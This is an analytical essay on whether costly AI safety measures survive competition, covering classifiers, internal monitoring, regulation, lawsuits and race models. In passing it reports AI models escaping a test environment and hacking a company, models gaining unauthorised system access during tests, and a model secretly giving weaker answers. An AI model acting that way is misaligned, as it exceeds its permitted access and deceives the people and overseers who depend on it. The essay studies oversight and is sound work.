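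Developers can use the same method on closed models. Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and that model's classifiers intervene less often than Fable 5's.

### Pauses and monitoring inside the companies

Some of the largest costs never reach customers directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, was still paused on August 21.

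OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models it uses internally. Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) reports that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, though not to all of OpenAI's internal computing. The system resembles Anthropic's classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it checks the model's internal numbers at every word or part of a word and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Anthropic's system adds only about 1%, perhaps because investigating what an agent has done takes far more work than reading a conversation.

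Leike's essay suggests why a company might tolerate 20% here but not in a product. An internal model doesn't compete for customers, so a high tax matters only if the work is a large part of the budget. If safety research would normally take 1% of the cost of developing a model, a tax of 1,000% raises that to only 11%. Delay is a bigger problem because rivals keep working in the meantime.

Anthropic also briefly paused some training after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. No public order required either pause. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) observed that they seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. Investors may have been part of the reason for the pauses, along with the models' attacks.

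### What customers objected to

Some developers who build products on Claude disliked the interventions enough to look for alternatives. The founder of a company that routes requests to AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This is one founder's account, and figures on how many customers left would be better evidence. But Anthropic also said Fable 5.1 was meant partly to address customer feedback on safeguards.

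The strongest reaction was to a safeguard that Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to people doing certain kinds of advanced AI development, without telling them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers called this sabotage within hours of the launch, and that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible.

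The change made the safeguard worse by the usual measures. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Many critics opposed the restriction itself, but their anger at the secrecy suggests that customers want to know when they are getting a worse answer, as well as wanting few refusals.

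Business customers objected instead to Anthropic's requirement that they let it keep their Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. Anthropic imposed the rule because an attacker can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously harm its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. OpenAI then announced a system that it said could detect attacks spread over many requests without keeping customers' data.

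Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Fable 5 because of the data retention requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. They have to notify their customers and update contracts when they add another company that holds sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 businesses asked instead to keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and to have their own staff review anything the software flagged.

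Those businesses generally accepted the monitoring itself. It can reveal that someone has stolen an employee's password, which is useful to a bank whether or not it worries about AI. In September, Anthropic announced a free system built to meet these requirements. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the models with no retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up some protection to keep those customers.

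Consumers can also become attached to behaviour that a developer considers unsafe. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and OpenAI promised within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protests can't be attributed to the reduced flattery alone, because GPT-5 differed in many other ways and OpenAI had removed the old model without warning.

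The protest may also have made demand look larger than it was. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Free users couldn't select it, so that figure understates its popularity, but it suggests OpenAI could have ignored the protest without losing much revenue.

### What the new rules require

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable models, but most of the rules let developers choose their safety methods.

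| Rule | Timing | Main requirements | Does it compel a safety method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Only what the company puts in its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No particular method; mainly disclosure |
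| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | An audit, but no particular safeguard |
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 | No, because the commitments are voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Test the riskiest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Yes in general terms, but the developer chooses how |

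SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to screen requests for help with biological weapons can therefore be penalized for quietly switching off the classifier that does the screening. But the company writes its own framework, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. The company can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

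New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. An 8% loss on a coding test could easily cost the company more, so the fine alone would not persuade it to accept that loss.

Illinois's audits may matter more in the long run. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required annual independent audits of these developers. Auditors can check whether a developer is running the safeguards it describes in public, which customers mostly can't do. But developers might not comply with the requirement, since few employers appeared to comply with New York City's audit law for hiring tools.

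The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Depending on those standards, the Accord could require more than the state laws do, but a company could still withdraw.

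A developer can easily change a voluntary commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and argued that a developer that paused alone might fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, although it was no longer bound to.

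The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to use safety methods. It requires developers of the riskiest models to test them against attacks and reduce the risks they find. It doesn't specify how many refusals of harmless requests developers should tolerate, or how much performance they should give up. US regulators left lenders similarly unsure how much performance to give up for fairer models, but they also inspected those lenders routinely.

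### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The strongest government action against a particular model used export controls rather than these laws. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using that model or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same things. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable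 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic therefore lost almost three weeks of sales and resumed them with a more intrusive product. The order didn't specify a safeguard, but it gave the company a strong reason to satisfy the officials who could lift it. It applied only to Anthropic, although by the company's account rival models had the same weakness. Anthropic later called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would suit a company that already pays for expensive safeguards, since its rivals would have to pay for them too.

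### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits have put pressure on AI developers over a different kind of safety, the protection of people who use chatbots for company or advice. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry and it wants to work with the states.

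A lawsuit doesn't force a company to use a safety method until a court issues an order or the company settles. A settlement could be very specific, as Meta's was for housing ads. Where the states claim that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safer than it was, OpenAI could respond more cheaply by changing the description instead of the product.

The threat of liability may already have had some effect. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and launched them at the end of September. The timing suggests the lawsuit at least hurried the company, though wide publicity could have done the same without it.

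Raine had been using GPT-4o, the model other users had demanded back earlier that month. His parents blamed his death partly on the agreeable manner those users missed. Parental controls let OpenAI respond to the family's complaint without taking much away from those users, because the controls apply only to teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Making the model less agreeable for everyone would have protected vulnerable adults too, but it would have alienated more of the subscribers who had just protested.

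## How far does this record predict the fate of costly AI safety methods?

The record of lenders, advertisers and phone makers is a fairly good guide to what AI developers will do with safety methods that benefit their own customers. It is a weaker guide to methods meant to prevent rare disasters, because the harm could exceed anything a company can pay and nobody can measure the protection directly. In economic models of AI races, competition puts these methods under heavy pressure, but the results depend on how much a developer gains by being first.

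### Four predictions

If AI safety follows the earlier cases, companies should adopt cheap methods without being forced to, as large lenders seem to have done with monotonicity constraints. Anthropic's screening of conversations fits this pattern, since the company kept it and made it much cheaper. Text watermarks, which OpenAI was slow to adopt, fit only if we count the risk of losing customers as a cost.

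Safety methods that stay costly will probably need an inspector, or somebody else with the power to impose them. Anthropic is the main exception so far, because it adopted Fable's costly safeguards mostly without being forced to. But it had a lead over its rivals, and only a few months have passed, whereas Google worked on the Privacy Sandbox for almost five years before it gave up on removing cookies. A better test would come if a competitor moved well ahead. If Anthropic then kept equally strict safeguards for another year, the prediction would look wrong for at least one important company.

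Rules that require only documents will probably produce only documents, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools didn't reliably produce even those. AI developers already publish a lot. For example, Anthropic's voluntary commitments page lists a policy on catastrophic risks, first published in 2023, and a separate compliance framework. California requires large developers to follow what they publish, so it matters how specific their promises are. A company can hardly break a promise to use "suitable" safeguards, unlike a promise to block 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

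The record's final prediction is that companies will loosen methods with large drawbacks until the drawbacks are small. Fable's safeguards became less intrusive within months of its launch, but drawbacks can also shrink because a method improves, as happened with Gboard's private training. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier seems to be mostly an improvement of this kind. Only the cybersecurity change, which came partly from looser rules, clearly supports the prediction.

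### What gives a company a reason to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that AI companies face weaker pressure from customers, liability and regulation to make safe products than companies in other industries do. Customers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a model is, some harms would be too diffuse or too large for lawsuits to compensate, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily to avoid national rules.

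Competition can weaken these reasons further when being first is valuable. A developer that cuts testing to launch sooner improves its chances of being first, which gives its rivals a reason to cut testing too. If they do, all of them may end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

Drug companies also want to launch quickly. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't compete away safety is that regulation, liability and customers already make them bear much of the cost of unsafe products. This agrees with the evidence from lending, where competition didn't stop large lenders from testing for discrimination while examiners were checking.

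The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which may not exist. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy the leader's knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. If so, a developer loses less by taking its time, but a company that relies on its lead to sustain burdensome safeguards can't expect to keep that lead for long.

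### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a simple game. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if its rival wins or there is a disaster. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5.

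If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its expected payoff is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so the cut is worthwhile. The rival can reason the same way, and the cuts continue until both teams choose 0.5. At that point, a team's expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238 if it cut its safety to 0.4, and to 0.243 if it raised its safety to 0.6.

The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have got if both had stayed fully safe. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the teams settle on

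s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

where n is the number of teams and µ is the top of the capability range. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

| Version of the example | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, as above | 0.5 | 50% |
| Four teams | 0.25 | 75% |
| A rival's safe success is worth half as much as winning | 1 | 0% |
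| Capability ranges from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Both teams know both capabilities | Varies | 67% |

When capability varies more between teams, a team gains little by skipping precautions, because the difference in skill usually decides the race anyway. A team similarly gains little by skipping a method that reduces accuracy only slightly, which supports the prediction that such methods spread on their own.

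The percentages come from the numbers chosen for the example, so they don't measure the actual risk from AI. The game also has only one race and one prize, and nobody can inspect the teams or sue them. It shows why careful companies might become careless, but not how careless real companies would become.

### More firms, and rivals with looser limits

In most newer models, extra competitors make things worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

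One careful company may not reduce the risk of catastrophe much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing while AI automates more and more research. It starts from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a published scenario. A rule holding all three labs to the best common pace would cut this to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow a little too, but the risk would fall only to 57%.

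The labs in Gan's model also respond to better safety research by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but it falls only to 66% because the labs speed up. For this reason, Gan expects the audits in the White House Accord to reduce risk without slowing the race. The size of these effects depends heavily on the assumed scenario. Still, a company can keep a safety method at full strength and use some of the extra safety margin to take other risks, which is a problem the credit cases didn't have.

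Newcomers may face weaker safety demands than established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a market in which a large company must train its model partly for safety to protect its reputation, while a newcomer faces a looser limit. Data labelled for safety pull the large company's model away from the best-performing answers, so it benefits less from each increase in data. If the newcomer has no safety limit, a calculation using a figure drawn from real language models shows that, over some range, it can keep up with a 16-fold increase in the large company's data by increasing its own only 8-fold. As the large company's data grow further, the newcomer eventually needs hardly any more.

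The analysis uses linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. The newcomer's advantage also shrinks as safe answers and useful answers become more alike. Still, the analysis gives a reason to worry about rules that apply only above a revenue threshold, such as New York's. Such rules spare small companies costs they may be unable to afford, but they could also help less careful developers catch up with more careful ones.

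Competition can sometimes delay a launch instead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can launch now or test first. Launching early wins market share but reveals whether the technology is safe, which helps the rival. When testing is imprecise, each firm may therefore wait for the other to launch first. A race is more likely when the first mover gains more, or when the two firms' systems are similar enough to share flaws.

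People in an experiment responded more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves had a higher immediate payoff but raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum that varied between groups. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

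A later analysis of 338 participants found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. It found weaker evidence that falling behind made them less careful. This would fit Anthropic's willingness to accept costly safeguards while it was ahead, but the researchers hadn't designed the study to test that effect, and a short game between strangers is weak evidence of how a company with lawyers and a board would act.

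### Where the comparison breaks down

AI accidents could hurt people who have never used the product. Askell and colleagues compare this to faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but the filing still illustrates which risks a company has to account for.

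Some of the earlier cases also involved harm to outsiders. A person refused a loan brings the lender no revenue, and somebody who never sees a housing ad pays Meta nothing. Companies gave up little voluntarily in those cases, and most of the change came from examinations or a court settlement. The record therefore supports the prediction that protections for outsiders need external pressure when they reduce accuracy.

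The possible size of the harm is a more serious difference. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing $4 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would be well worth the money to society, but it would cost the company more than it saved. This is Shavell's argument about parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, which *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) also applies to small AI companies that offer legal help.

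Insurance could close some of the gap. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, so the main difficulty is extreme losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that leading developers could jointly own a non-profit insurer and cover each other against catastrophes. This would give them a financial reason to inspect one another's safeguards, although even their combined assets might not cover the worst cases.

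A developer might not need to bear all the harm to make good decisions. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm's incentives match society's when its share of the potential harm equals its share of the benefits. If the firm keeps a third of the value its product creates and consumers get the rest, it should be liable for a third of the damage. In the example above, that third would be about $1.3 trillion, still more than six times the developer's assets.

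The benefits of AI safety methods are also harder to measure. A lender can calculate AUC from thousands of loans whose outcomes it knows. An AI developer can measure how much a safeguard reduces performance by testing the model with and without it, but can't count the disasters it prevented. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through a century without one would rise from 37% to 61%, so even a hundred years of experience might not show whether it worked. Executives therefore have to compare a loss they can measure with a benefit they can only estimate, as they did with adversarial training.

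Borders also matter more for AI safety methods than they did for insurance and lending. Europe's ban on pricing insurance by sex lasted partly because it covered every insurer in the market, and few American borrowers could get a car loan from a lender abroad. A government can still set conditions for any AI company that sells to its residents, as the EU did with watermarks, but it has much less power over a person who downloads a foreign model's weights and removes the safeguards.

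Supervision also developed slowly. In US lending, the examiners' guidance on credit scoring came twenty years after the disparate impact rule. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in about three months. An examiner who needed a year to understand a safeguard could find that it no longer existed. The US government did act within days in June 2026, but its order took Anthropic's models offline, which does not replace routine inspection.

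### Where the comparison holds

Few companies lead the AI field, which is a big advantage for a regulator. US credit rules cover hundreds of thousands of creditors, while only six companies joined the White House Accord. A regulator could afford a permanent team of examiners at each of the six. This is probably the most useful similarity to lending, because lending staff thought routine examinations influenced their work more than lawsuits did. The examiners would not help with developers outside the group, including those that publish their weights abroad.

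The leading developers also depend on business customers, who have their own reputations to protect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses customers, so it is willing to pay for a safer model or to train the model further itself. In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally leads such businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the model may still spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit to its customers.

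A bad enough failure would hurt the developer as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when the prospect of harm to themselves would be enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

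Both firms race when the risk is low, and hold back to let safety catch up when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026 and that the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. Such statements could help if the companies are in the middle range, but would achieve little if each privately thinks the risk is low.

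The models lead to different conclusions about whether openness helps. In the 2013 race model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, because a close contest tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival can react. Their model seems closer to today's industry, in which the same companies watch each other and release new AI systems every few months. If they are right, requiring developers to disclose what their internal systems can do might change behaviour more than New York's hiring audits did, because competitors would read the disclosures.

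Fear of disaster is a limited motive, however. Many serious harms would not come close to ending a developer's profits. Also, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ruins both firms, no matter which one caused it, so a careful company could pay for years of safeguards and still be ruined by a careless rival.

### Do safety and usefulness coincide?

A more hopeful view is that safety and usefulness conflict less than most of this analysis suggests. A model that follows instructions, admits mistakes and doesn't delete files by accident is both safer and more useful. InstructGPT's success with customers fits this view. If most safety work is like this, competition will encourage it, and developers will treat much of the alignment tax as ordinary product development.

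Tsoy's results give this view some support, but part of that support comes from the model's assumption that spending more on safety never makes the AI less useful. The analysis also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it describes a market for fixing everyday errors, where the hopeful view is most likely to be true anyway.

The main reply is that customers pay to avoid failures that harm them and that they can notice. If an agent deletes a customer's files once in a thousand tasks, its developer will soon hear about it. But if the agent would help an attacker only in response to one very unusual request, ordinary customers have no reason to pay extra for a fix. They may even prefer the product without the fix, since a biologist who asks about viruses, for example, regards a refusal as a defect.

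The hopeful view is probably right about a large share of safety work, including much of the training that makes models honest and obedient. But it gives little reason to expect developers to keep classifiers that block legitimate scientists, or to pause a profitable training run. Better methods may reduce these costs, but until then someone has to decide that the protection is worth the lost sales.

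### How to recognise survival in name only

A developer could keep every safeguard it has announced and still weaken them all. The clearest evidence would come from testing successive versions in the same way and reporting the protection together with the cost. Here is how the results might look for a classifier that blocks dangerous requests:

| Version | Dangerous test requests blocked, out of 1,000 | Harmless requests refused, per million |
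|---|---|---|
| At launch | 950 | 4,000 |
| After a real improvement | 945 | 500 |
| After dilution | 600 | 500 |

A company could truthfully announce an 88% drop in mistaken refusals whether its classifier had become better or weaker. Only the first column of results shows which happened. The testers should keep some requests secret and replace them regularly, since a developer could otherwise train the classifier to recognise the test.

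Exemptions can weaken a safeguard without changing its settings. If a classifier still blocks 950 of the 1,000 requests but the company has switched it off for customers who send 40% of the traffic, its average protection has fallen by about 40%. That may be reasonable if those customers are carefully vetted hospitals and security firms, but it would be harder to defend if they were exempted only because they buy the most.

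Monitoring of internal models needs a different test, because a system can flag suspicious behaviour that nobody investigates. An auditor could stage a few harmless imitations of an AI agent trying to steal data or disable a control, then record how many the staff noticed and how long they took to stop each one. Measuring the computing power used for monitoring would be a poor substitute, because it wouldn't show whether anyone reads the alerts.

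When a model must pass safety tests before release, the auditor should ask what the test results have changed. If a company launched ten models without delaying, redesigning or restricting any of them, all ten might have been safe. But that record would be much weaker evidence of safety if the company had twice relaxed the passing standard in the month before a launch, after seeing draft results.
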